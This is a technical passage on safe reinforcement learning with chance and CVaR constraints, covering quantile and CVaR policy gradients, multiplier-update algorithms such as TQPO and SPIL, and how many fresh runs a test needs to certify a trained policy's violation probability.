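Let F(x; θ) = P(C ≤ x) be the distribution function of the total cost. The (1 − δ) quantile, known in finance as Value-at-Risk, is the lowest cost level that at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs stay within:

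q(θ) = min{x : F(x; θ) ≥ 1 − δ}.

If p(θ) ≤ δ, then at least 1 − δ of runs have a cost of at most ℓ, so q(θ), the lowest level that at least 1 − δ of runs stay within, is at most ℓ. Conversely, if q(θ) ≤ ℓ, then at least 1 − δ of runs stay within q(θ) and therefore within ℓ, so p(θ) ≤ δ. The two constraints therefore permit exactly the same policies. In the one-step example, q(θ) = θ + 1.645, so requiring q(θ) ≤ 2 again gives θ ≤ 0.355.

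The two forms have different slopes, however. In the low-noise example, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the derivative of p(θ) is almost zero at θ = 4. The quantile there is 4.33 and its derivative is still 1, so the derivative gives a clear direction for changing θ.

But a quantile can jump where the violation probability changes smoothly. Suppose each run of a robot has a cost of either almost 0 or about 100. As the share of expensive runs rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the 95% quantile jumps from almost 0 to about 100. If the cost is 1 when a collision occurs and 0 otherwise, the quantile is always 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

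### The gradient of a quantile

Suppose the cost has a density f(x; θ). Then F(q(θ); θ) = 1 − δ for every θ. A change in θ affects the left side by changing the distribution and by moving the quantile, and the two effects must cancel:

∇F(q; θ) + f(q; θ)∇q(θ) = 0, so ∇q(θ) = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ).

Here ∇F is the gradient with the cost level fixed at q. In the example, F(x; θ) = Φ(x − θ), so −∇F and f both equal φ(1.645) = 0.103 and their ratio is 1, as it should be.

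The numerator is familiar. It equals E[1[C > q] S(τ)], the unsafe-weighted likelihood-ratio formula with the quantile in place of the limit.

The density at q is hard to estimate because only runs that land close to q help, and in a batch of 100 only about four fall within 0.2 of it. The estimate then has a standard error of roughly 50%, and because it is in the denominator, a value near zero produces a very large gradient. Kernel smoothing also involves a trade-off between noise and bias. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023) add, in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, that earlier estimators of quantile gradients need formulas for the dynamics and the reward, which are usually unavailable in reinforcement learning.

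### Two updates at different speeds

Jiang and colleagues avoid the density by leaving it out. It is a positive number, so −∇F points in the same direction as ∇q. Their algorithm, Quantile-Based Policy Optimization (QPO), maximises a low quantile of the reward. Applied to a high quantile of cost, it makes two updates after every episode:

1. If the run cost more than the current estimate q̂, raise q̂ by β(1 − δ). Otherwise, lower it by βδ.
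2. If the run cost more than q̂, subtract γS(τ) from θ. Otherwise, leave θ alone.

With δ = 0.05, a run that exceeds the estimate raises it by 0.95β, and 19 runs below it bring it back down. The estimate therefore settles where 5% of runs exceed it.

The policy's step size γ has to shrink faster than β so that q̂ can keep up with the changing policy. Jiang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of q̂ is of order β + (γ/β)², where the first term comes from the noise in single episodes and the second from q̂ lagging behind the policy. They also prove convergence to the best policy under smoothness and curvature conditions. A neural network generally won't satisfy the curvature condition, and they then expect convergence only to a local optimum.

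A second version, QPPO, updates the policy several times per episode by reusing parts of the same trajectory, with clipped importance weights. The tests compared it with PPO, which maximises the average reward. In one toy task, every action had an average reward of zero, but the rewards of some actions varied more than others. PPO learned nothing, while QPO and QPPO raised the 25% quantile. In three single-stage inventory tasks, QPPO's 10% quantile of profit was 3% to 14% higher than PPO's, and its average profit was at most about 1% lower. In a simulated market, PPO put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, whereas QPPO hedged.

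These experiments maximise a quantile instead of constraining one, and at their quantile levels of 10% and 25%, many runs fall in the tail. So they provide little evidence about a tolerance of one in ten thousand.

Leaving out the density also changes the multiplier needed in a constrained problem. In the one-step example, reward and constraint balance at λ = 1 with the true quantile gradient, but at λ = 9.70 without the density. A penalty on p(θ) gives the same 9.70, because at the solution the quantile equals the limit, so −∇F equals ∇p(θ).

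### Algorithms for quantile constraints

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) adapts the policy gradient theorem to the quantile by approximating the quantile's gradient. Its algorithm, QCPO, learns the distribution of the total cost instead of just the mean. It estimates the quantile and the tail probability using large deviation theory, which describes how quickly the probabilities of extreme totals decay, and enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. According to the paper, the trained policies met the required violation probability.

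Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that QCPO has to assume a form for the cost distribution, and that an inaccurate assumption can make the policy too cautious. Their own algorithm, TQPO, takes the quantile directly from each batch of runs and averages it with earlier estimates. It updates the policy with PPO, using a penalty based on whether a run's cost exceeds q̂, and leaves out the density as QPO does. (The printed formulas penalise runs that stay below the quantile. This is probably a misprint, because such a penalty would push costs up.)

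The usual multiplier update adds a multiple of q̂ − ℓ to λ. Early in training the quantile may be several times the limit, so λ rises quickly. Costs are not negative, so once the policy is safe, q̂ can be at most ℓ below the limit. λ therefore falls slowly, and the policy stays too cautious for a long time.

TQPO's tilted update raises and lowers λ at different rates. Let w be the estimated probability that the quantile estimate is below the limit, and c a small constant. The rate is (w + c)/(1 + c) for increases and (1 − w + c)/(1 + c) for decreases. With c = 0.1 and w = 0, λ rises at a rate of 0.09 and falls at a rate of 1. The rates are equal when the estimates fall equally often on both sides of the limit. λ therefore rises most slowly while the policy is unsafe, a drawback that matters little in a simulator but could cause harm on a real robot.

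Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on three navigation tasks, where each time step with a collision counted as 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode. They used five training runs for each setting.

| Task and required safety | QCPO safety | QCPO return | TQPO safety | TQPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 92% | 8.6 | 89% | 16.1 |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 97% | 2.1 | 95% | 14.2 |
| DynamicEnv, 90% | 91% | 10.0 | 90% | 14.4 |
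| DynamicEnv, 95% | 97% | 3.5 | 94% | 12.5 |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 92% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.77 |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | 94% | −1.43 | 93% | −0.66 |

A version of PPO that limited the average cost kept that average near 15 but was safe on fewer than 70% of runs.

According to the abstract, TQPO "fully meets safety requirements", but its average safety was one or two points below target in three of the six settings. The evidence for its higher returns is stronger. On SimpleEnv and DynamicEnv, TQPO with a 95% target was safer than QCPO with a 90% target and still earned more, so its higher returns don't come only from taking more risk.

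The tilt accounts for much of this advantage. With a 95% target on DynamicEnv, TQPO without the tilt had a return of 5.3. On SimpleEnv it had a return of 10.3, so most of the improvement over QCPO there came from other differences between the two algorithms. Fixed rates of 0.2 for increasing λ and 0.8 for decreasing it also gave high returns, but safety fell to 92%. With these rates, λ falls more readily than it rises, so it settles only when the quantile tends to be above the limit.

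Li and colleagues also prove convergence to the optimal solution. However, the proof replaces the PPO loss with the exact Lagrangian and assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy's parameters, so it does not cover the algorithm they tested.

### The average cost of the worst runs

Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction δ of runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it can be written as a minimum:

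CVaR(θ) = min over η of {η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ},

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by P(C > η)/δ times as much. The two effects balance when P(C > η) = δ, so the best η is the quantile. At that point, the formula adds the average excess of the worst runs to the quantile, which gives their average cost.

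Every run in the worst fraction δ has a cost of at least q(θ), so the average cost of these runs, CVaR(θ), is also at least q(θ). If CVaR(θ) ≤ ℓ, then q(θ) ≤ ℓ and the chance constraint holds.

The CVaR constraint is never stricter than the constraints based on Markov's or Cantelli's inequality. For non-negative costs, setting η = 0 in the formula gives E[C]/δ, and the Markov constraint requires this to be at most ℓ. CVaR uses the η that minimises the formula, so it is never larger than E[C]/δ. Tangri and Calliess point out that the Cantelli constraint limits the highest CVaR of any distribution with the same mean and variance, so every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the CVaR constraint.

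In the one-step example, the worst 5% of draws average θ + 2.063, so the CVaR constraint permits θ up to −0.063, compared with 0.355 under the exact chance constraint and −2.36 under Cantelli's bound with cost x. At θ = −0.063, 2.0% of draws are unsafe, less than half the 5% allowed. A designer could recover the lost reward by averaging over a larger tail. Limiting the average of the worst 12.5% of draws to 2 gives almost exactly θ = 0.355. But this fraction depends on the cost distribution, so the designer would have to find it by trial and would lose the guarantee that at most 5% of draws are unsafe.

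### A gradient without the density

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derive a gradient for CVaR that a program can estimate from trajectories. They work with the lowest rewards, but the argument is the same for the highest costs. Start from two integrals over the tail:

∫ f(x; θ) dx = δ and CVaR(θ) = (1/δ) ∫ x f(x; θ) dx, both from q(θ) to infinity.

Differentiating the first gives

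∫ ∇f(x; θ) dx − f(q; θ)∇q = 0,

where the second term comes from the moving boundary. Differentiating the second gives

∇CVaR = (1/δ) [∫ x∇f(x; θ) dx − q f(q; θ)∇q].

The first equation shows that f(q; θ)∇q equals ∫ ∇f(x; θ) dx. After this substitution the density at the quantile disappears:

∇CVaR = (1/δ) ∫ (x − q)∇f(x; θ) dx.

The likelihood-ratio identity then turns the integral into an average over trajectories:

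∇CVaR(θ) = (1/δ) E[(C(τ) − q)⁺ S(τ)].

To estimate it, the program sorts the N runs by cost, takes q̂ as the level that δN of them exceed, multiplies each excess C − q̂ by the run's score, and divides the total by δN. For example, suppose that at θ = 0 the five largest of 100 draws are as follows, and the sixth largest is 1.64, so q̂ = 1.64:

| Draw | Contribution to the CVaR gradient | Contribution to the gradient of p(θ) |
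|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.022 |
| 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| Total | 0.92 | 0.048 |

The true values are 1 and 0.054. The other 95 draws contribute nothing to either estimate.

Subtracting q̂ is essential because without it the estimate is an ordinary policy gradient applied to the costs of the worst runs, which would average 4.4 instead of 1 in the example. The subtraction accounts for the moving boundary of the tail, so it changes the mean, unlike an ordinary baseline, which only reduces variance.

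The gradient estimate is biased because q̂ comes from the same runs. Tamar and colleagues bound this bias at order 1/√N, assuming among other things that costs are bounded and have no repeated values. The batch size has to grow during training to guarantee convergence, though it can grow very slowly.

They tested the method on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once, which is risky because it requires building deep wells. Training on the worst 5% of games gave a policy that avoided wells, with a lower average score but higher scores in its worst games. When they trained on the worst 1% of games in batches of 200, only two games per batch fell in the tail, and importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence.

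### When the size of the excess helps

If the limit is 25, a violation indicator has the same value for a cost of 26 as for a cost of 1,000. If a policy change would reduce the cost of every bad run of a robot from 100 to 60, the violation probability would stay the same, so its gradient does not favour the change, but CVaR would fall. This makes CVaR useful early in training, when a policy may be far over the limit.

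Using the size of the excess does not always reduce the noise, because the largest costs get the most weight. The relative variances per draw in the one-step example, with the quantile known exactly, are:

| θ | Gradient of p(θ) | Quantile direction, −∇F | Gradient of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.355 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| 0 | 44 | 20 | 45 |
| −1 | 745 | 20 | 45 |

The quantile and CVaR estimates always use a fraction δ of the runs, so they do not get worse as the policy becomes safer, but they do get worse as δ shrinks. If δ is one in ten thousand, a batch of 1,000 runs will usually contain no run from the true tail.

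The CVaR gradient can also vanish. If 10% of runs end in a collision and every collision has a cost of 1, the five worst runs in 100 all have a cost of 1, and q̂ is also 1. Every excess over q̂ is then zero, so the gradient is zero even though the policy is unsafe. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this problem because they assume continuous rewards, and adds quantile gradients to strengthen the signal.

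CVaR may be the better constraint in its own right if larger overruns do more harm, as with financial losses or flood damage. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR penalises each additional unit of cost after an episode exceeds the limit. The earlier policy that costs 1,000 in three of 100 episodes satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but its CVaR is 600. If all collisions are equally bad, it is natural to limit their probability instead. With a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of zero, a CVaR constraint would allow no collisions.

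### Lagrangian algorithms and their successors

The main early algorithms for both kinds of constraint come from Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, which appeared as a journal article in 2017. For CVaR, they treat η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula as one more variable to train. In the notation used here, the Lagrangian is

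J(θ) − λ(η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ − ℓ),

and training adjusts three things at different speeds:

- The threshold η changes fastest. It rises if more than a fraction δ of runs cost more than η, and falls otherwise.
- The policy follows the score of each run, weighted by its reward minus (λ/δ)(C − η)⁺.
- The multiplier λ changes slowest. It rises while η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ is above ℓ, and falls while it is below.

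Because η is a separate variable, the gradient estimates for this Lagrangian are unbiased, whereas estimates that take the quantile from the same batch are biased. A chance constraint uses the indicator in place of the excess and doesn't need η.

Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, in which the state includes the cost so far. They prove convergence to locally optimal policies for finite problems with bounded episode lengths, if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements, where the CVaR versions kept worst-case revenue above a company's target. Li and colleagues criticise the trajectory-based version for updating the policy only once per batch.

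Later algorithms reuse data more efficiently or limit the size of each update. They include CPPO and CVaR-CPO, which Tangri and Calliess compared with Canary. CVaR-CPO uses a distributional critic, which learns the whole distribution of future costs from each state and action. WCSAC learns only the mean and variance of future costs and assumes they are normally distributed, which can badly understate the tail.

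Using a distributional critic to pick the action with the best CVaR at every step need not give the best CVaR for the whole run. Suppose a drone has a fault on 5% of flights and other flights cost nothing. After a fault, a safe repair always costs 10, while a gamble costs 50 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. At that point, the CVaR for δ = 0.05 is 10 for the repair and 50 for the gamble, so the step-by-step rule selects the repair. Over all flights, however, the worst 5% cost 10 on average with the repair and only 5 with the gamble. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik (2022) in which the step-by-step rule converges to a policy that is optimal in neither sense. The policy can avoid this mistake by tracking η minus the cost so far, much like a remaining budget, and minimising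 the expected excess.

CPPO and CVaR-CPO both exceeded the 2% tolerance on the walking robot in the comparison with Canary. A policy that satisfied the CVaR constraint could not have exceeded 2%, so the algorithms must often have failed to enforce it. The guarantee depends on the true CVaR, but at this tolerance only two runs in a batch of 100 can be used to estimate it.

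## Using the gradient in a constrained update, and checking the trained policy

An estimate of ∇p(θ) gives the direction in which violations become more frequent, but not how much reward to give up to avoid them. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ sets that trade-off, and training may oscillate or stall if the program adjusts λ badly.

### One training iteration

A basic iteration has four steps:

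1. Run the current policy N times and mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe.
2. Estimate ∇J(θ), ∇p(θ) and p(θ) from these runs.
3. Update the policy: θ ← θ + α(∇J − λ∇p), where α is a small step size.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ(p̂ − δ)), where α_λ is a second step size and p̂ is the observed share of unsafe runs.

Suppose the one-step example starts from θ = 0 and λ = 5, with α = 0.1 and α_λ = 10, and two of 100 draws exceed the limit, at 2.2 and 2.6. Then p̂ is 0.02 and the estimate of ∇p(θ) is 0.048. The reward gradient is 1, so the combined direction is 1 − 5 × 0.048 = 0.76 and θ rises to 0.076. Because p̂ is below the 5% tolerance, λ falls to 4.7.

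The multiplier at the solution is 9.70, so λ has just moved the wrong way. It starts to rise only after θ has passed 0.355 and the policy has become unsafe. By the time λ is large enough to pull θ back, it may overshoot. With exact gradients and small steps, θ and λ spiral around the solution in this example if α_λ is more than about 64 times α. The step sizes above have a ratio of 100, so they produce a spiral that shrinks over time.

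### Updating after every trajectory

Chen and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier λ after every trajectory, so the observed violation frequency is always 0 or 1. With δ = 0.05, λ falls by 0.05α_λ after a safe trajectory and rises by 0.95α_λ after a violation, so 19 safe trajectories cancel one violation.

Violations don't arrive exactly every 20 runs, so λ keeps moving even when the policy is right. The table starts from the correct multiplier of 9.70 with α_λ = 1, and gives the policy to which training would move if it kept up with λ:

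| Next runs | New λ | Matching θ | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 safe runs | 6.70 | 0.60 | 8.0% |
| 19 safe runs and one violation | 9.70 | 0.355 | 5.0% |
| Two violations | 11.60 | 0.25 | 4.0% |

At p(θ) = 0.05, 60 safe runs in a row have a probability of about 5%, so long training will include many such streaks.

A smaller α_λ reduces these swings but slows the response. Chen and colleagues used α_λ = 0.002 in their navigation task, where lowering λ by 1 takes 10,000 safe runs. Larger batches also reduce the swings because they make p̂ less noisy.

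A fixed penalty avoids the oscillation but needs the right weight from the start. Chen and colleagues trained policies with several fixed weights on two navigation tasks. Larger weights gave safer policies with lower returns on both tasks. The weights ranged from 10 to 50 on the first task and from 50 to 1,500 on the second, so a good weight for one task may not work on another. In the same experiments, penalising the average number of unsafe steps instead of the violation probability generally gave lower returns at the same level of safety.

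### Guarantees for the average policy

Chen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the policies produced during training satisfy the chance constraint on average, and that the average reward of these policies is at least the best reward achievable under the constraint minus (ε + α_λ(1 − δ)²/2). With α_λ = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.0009.

The error ε comes from the policy update. The theorems assume that, for each λ, the program improves θ until J(θ) − λ(p(θ) − δ) is within ε of its global maximum. Chen and colleagues call this the "Ideal" version, but their experiments use a "Practical" version with one gradient step per multiplier update. The ideal step is rarely possible for a neural network, and it is impossible in the one-step example because the penalised objective has no maximum.

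The safety result holds because λ accumulates violations over the runs. If λ starts at zero, the number of violations in excess of the tolerance is at most λ/α_λ. As long as λ stays bounded, this excess eventually becomes a negligible share of all runs, but this can take a long time. For example, if λ is 20 after 250,000 runs with α_λ = 0.002, there may have been up to 10,000 excess violations, and the bound on the average violation frequency is 9%, compared with a tolerance of 5%.

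A good average does not imply that any single policy is good. One example is the robot that saves one minute with a shortcut on its first delivery and two minutes with one on its second, and is unsafe only if it takes both. If λ is slightly below 1, the ideal step selects the policy that always takes both shortcuts, which is unsafe on every run. If λ is slightly above 1, it selects the policy that takes only the second shortcut, which is always safe.

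Training therefore cycles through one policy that always violates the constraint and 19 that never do. The average violation probability is 5% and the average saving is 2.05 minutes, the most the constraint allows. But training never produces the actual solution, which takes the first shortcut on 5% of runs and the second on all of them, and the last policy may be the one that always violates the constraint. Drawing one of the saved policies at random before each run would meet the tolerance overall, but few designers would want to deploy that mixture.

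### Making the last policy converge

Montenegro and colleagues add a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ(p̂ − δ − ωλ)), with a small ω > 0.

For a fixed policy, λ now settles at (p − δ)⁺/ω instead of growing without limit. Substituting this value into the objective gives

J(θ) − ((p(θ) − δ)⁺)²/(2ω),

which is a quadratic penalty on the excess violation probability. With ω = 0.01, the delivery robot's best policy takes the first shortcut on 6% of runs and always takes the second. Training can now settle on a single policy, but its violation probability exceeds the tolerance by ωλ, or one percentage point. Montenegro and colleagues point out that a slightly stricter limit can remove such an excess.

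They prove that the last policy approaches the global optimum, under conditions that include a saddle point of the Lagrangian and gradient estimates with bounded variance. The most demanding condition is gradient domination, which roughly requires that a policy with a small gradient be nearly as good as the best policy. This rules out poor local optima. To reach an error of ε from sampled gradients, the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁶ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, depending on the strength of this condition. Halving the error therefore takes roughly 16 to 64 times as many samples.

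The algorithm can be run with chance constraints, but the proof only covers limits on expected cost. Montenegro and colleagues state that their guarantees do not generally carry over to other risk measures, because smoothness or gradient domination may fail. For a chance constraint, the violation probability is often smooth in θ, so gradient domination is the main concern. The delivery robot example doesn't satisfy it, because always taking only the first shortcut is a poor local optimum when λ = 3. Research on last-iterate convergence for constrained MDPs continues in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

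### Borrowing from control engineering

Peng et al.'s SPIL paper treats λ as the control signal in a feedback loop meant to hold the violation probability at δ. A quadratic penalty makes λ proportional to the current excess, p − δ. The usual Lagrangian update makes λ depend on the sum of all past excesses, so it acts as an integral controller.

A proportional controller leaves a permanent error, because λ is positive only while the policy violates the constraint. In the one-step example, a proportional weight of 80 gives a violation probability of 11%. Reducing this to 6% requires a weight of about 840, but gradient ascent then becomes unstable at step sizes above 0.15, compared with 0.48 at a weight of 80. An integral controller removes the permanent error but reacts late and overshoots.

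SPIL combines the two. With Δ = p̂ − δ, each iteration computes

I ← max(0, I + K_S Δ) and λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I),

where K_P and K_I are fixed weights. The policy step is divided by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause a huge jump. The policy gradient itself comes from the smoothed indicator described earlier.

The factor K_S, which Peng and colleagues call integral separation, limits how fast I grows while the policy is very unsafe. In their simulations, K_S was 0 when the violation probability exceeded the tolerance by more than 20 percentage points, 0.3 when the excess was between 5 and 20 points, and 1 otherwise.

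Integral separation matters most when the tolerance is strict. Suppose the required safety is 99.9% and the policy is unsafe on half its runs for the first ten updates. Without integral separation, I grows to about 5. Once every run is safe, I falls by only 0.001 per update, so the policy stays too cautious for the almost 5,000 updates it takes I to return to zero. With integral separation, I remains at zero during the first ten updates. The proportional term still gives λ = 7.5 with K_P = 15, but it disappears as soon as the policy is safe.

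Peng and colleagues tested the rule on the car-following task with required safety levels of 90% and 99.9%, using five training runs per method. The penalty method missed both targets with weights of 12 and 80, and it also oscillated with the larger weight. The Lagrangian method mostly met the targets but oscillated at 90%. SPIL met both without periodic oscillation and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method. In a separate test at 99.9% with deliberately unsafe starting policies, SPIL without integral separation became completely safe but earned a poor reward. Adding integral separation fixed this.

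The results were fairly insensitive to the settings. Across 13 combinations of K_P, K_I and the intermediate value of K_S, average safety stayed between 88.2% and 91.6%, with a target of 90%. It fell below the target in six of them, as one would expect from a controller that steers safety towards the target itself. A designer who needs at least 90% should therefore set a higher target during training.

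### Limiting the size of each step

At each update, trust-region methods such as CPO replace the reward and the violation probability with linear approximations, then find the best step that satisfies the approximate constraint without changing the policy too much. They usually measure this change by the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions. They don't carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

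In the one-step example, a KL limit of 0.005 allows θ to move by at most 0.1 per update. Starting from θ = 0, the first three updates take it to 0.3, where the violation probability is 4.46%. The straight-line approximation then permits a further step of 0.058, after which the true violation probability is 5.03%. Without the step limit, the first update would have overshot to 6.7%.

A small step reduces the error from the curve's changing slope, but not the sampling error in p̂. At θ = 0.3, the violation probability is only 0.54 percentage points below the tolerance, while the standard error of p̂ from 1,000 runs is 0.65 points. Sampling error can therefore easily make an unsafe policy appear safe, or the reverse. If the current policy appears unsafe and no permitted step can fix it, the program can take the permitted step that reduces violations most, as Canary does with its Cantelli constraint.

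### An algorithm that can decline to return a policy

Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm trains against a stricter tolerance of δ − 2ρ, where ρ is a safety margin, and accepts the trained policy only if it passes a safety test on new runs. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED".

The objective is again a quadratic penalty, with a fixed weight β on the square of the excess over δ − 2ρ. The gradient of the penalty is the excess multiplied by ∇p(θ). The program has to estimate these two factors from separate runs. In the one-step example at θ = 0, the product p(θ)p′(θ) is 0.0012. If the program used the same draw to estimate both factors, their product would average 0.054, because the indicator equals its own square.

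To reduce noise, the algorithm reuses its previous gradient estimate. It periodically computes a new estimate from a large batch, and in between uses small batches to estimate only how the gradient has changed, adding each change to the old estimate. To do this, it evaluates the same runs under both the old and the new parameters, using a likelihood ratio to correct for the difference between them. For example, if θ moves from 0 to 0.1, an unsafe draw at 2.5 contributes 2.4 to a fresh estimate of ∇p(θ) but only 0.44 to the estimated change. The noise reduction depends on small steps, and errors accumulate until the next large batch.

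Lu and Yi prove that the algorithm finds an approximately stationary policy using on the order of ε⁻³ samples, where ε is the expected error. At such a policy, the reward and constraint gradients nearly balance and the stricter constraint nearly holds. The proof assumes, among other things, that training starts from a policy that satisfies the stricter constraint. The policy it finds may still be a poor local optimum. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those visited during training, and it does not ensure that this policy will pass the safety test.

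They tried the algorithm on a small problem with eight decisions, each between a safe and a risky action. The violation probability had to be at most 13%. With ρ = 0.0035, training aimed for 12.3%. The results come from one training run:

| Policy | Return | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy's return | 4.167 | – |
| Randomly selected policy | 4.295 | 12.60% |
| Last policy | 4.362 | 12.77% |
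| Best policy found numerically with the true model | 4.510 | 13% |

Both trained policies exceeded 12.3%, as expected with a fixed penalty weight, but the margin kept them below 13%. The randomly selected policy achieved 37% of the possible improvement in return, compared with 57% for the last policy. Training took 168 million trajectories for a policy with only eight parameters, so the experiment does not show that the method is practical for neural networks.

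The selected policy was unsafe on 12.617% of 602,267 new runs. Adding the required margin of ρ/2 gives 12.792%, which is below 13%, so the algorithm accepted the policy.

### How many fresh runs a test needs

Whatever the training method, a designer can test the final policy by freezing it and counting violations on new, independent runs. The required number depends on the kind of statement the test should support. Each of these has 95% confidence:

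| Test | Runs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No violations observed | 149 | p is at most 0.02 |
| One-sided Hoeffding bound, margin 0.01 | 14,979 | p is at most p̂ + 0.01 |
| Lu and Yi's test, ρ = 0.01 | 73,778 | p is within 0.005 of p̂ |

The first number follows from the binomial distribution. If p were 0.02, the probability of no violations in n runs would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 149. The drone designer who accepts one collision in ten thousand flights would need about 30,000 flights without a collision to pass the same test.

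This test needs only 149 runs, but it rejects many good policies. A policy with p = 0.01 is well within a 2% tolerance, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing all 149 runs without a violation. Even a policy with p = 0.001 fails the test 14% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality can be used even when some sampled runs violate the constraint. For any true violation probability p, the probability that p exceeds the observed frequency p̂ by more than a margin m is at most exp(−2nm²), where n is the number of runs. Setting m = 0.01 and this bound to 0.05 gives 14,979 runs. The number is so large because the bound also holds at p = 0.5, where the observed frequency varies most. When violation probabilities are small, an exact binomial bound such as Clopper–Pearson requires far fewer runs. With a tolerance of 5%, an exact test with about 2,700 runs would accept a policy with p = 0.04 about 80%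 of the time.

Lu and Yi's formula for m constraints and an error probability ζ is

n = 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ², rounded up.

It gives a larger number for two reasons. The test adds ρ/2 to the observed frequency, so the margin here is 0.005, and halving a Hoeffding margin quadruples the number of runs. The bound is also two-sided, which adds another 23%. In return, the test not only rejects unsafe policies but also passes a policy with high probability if p is at most δ − ρ, because the observed frequency will then very likely be at most δ − ρ/2. This is why the training target is δ − 2ρ, which leaves one ρ for training errors and one for the test.

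### Why training runs and repeated tests are not enough

The runs collected during training come from earlier versions of the policy, and they tend to make the latest version look safer than it is. This is because, when a batch happens to contain no violations, the update moves the policy towards more reward and more risk.

Testing several candidates weakens the guarantee, as in the search for backoff margins. If 20 policies are each unsafe on just over 2% of runs, the chance that at least one passes the 149-run test is about 64%. The designer can correct for this by dividing the allowed error by the number of planned tests. With 20 tests, each policy must complete 297 runs without a violation. Retraining after an "UNRESOLVED" result and testing again counts as another test, and so does adding runs until the policy passes.

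The test has to use the policy exactly as it will run in practice. If the designer removes its random exploration after the test, the violation probability may change.

### Common symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient of p(θ) is exactly zero on every batch | The program differentiates the violation indicator, or lets the derivative pass through the sampled actions | Weight the score by the indicator and treat the actions as constants, or smooth the indicator |
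| The gradient is exactly zero on some batches | These batches contain no violations | Use larger batches, importance sampling, splitting or a safety critic |
| The policy's noise shrinks and the gradient vanishes or jumps | Less noise permits a higher reward | Set a minimum noise level |
| The smoothed constraint holds, but more than δ of runs are unsafe | The smoothing is too wide, or gives runs just over the limit too little weight | Count actual violations, then reduce the smoothing width or use a one-sided smoothing |
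| The multiplier oscillates | Its step size is too large, or p̂ is too noisy | Reduce the step size, use more runs per update or add a proportional term |
| The policy is safe but does almost nothing, and the multiplier is falling slowly | The multiplier grew too large early in training | Use integral separation, or restart with a smaller multiplier |
| The policy is safe but does almost nothing, and the multiplier is steady | A conservative substitute is much stricter than the chance constraint | Loosen the substitute and test the new policy on fresh runs |
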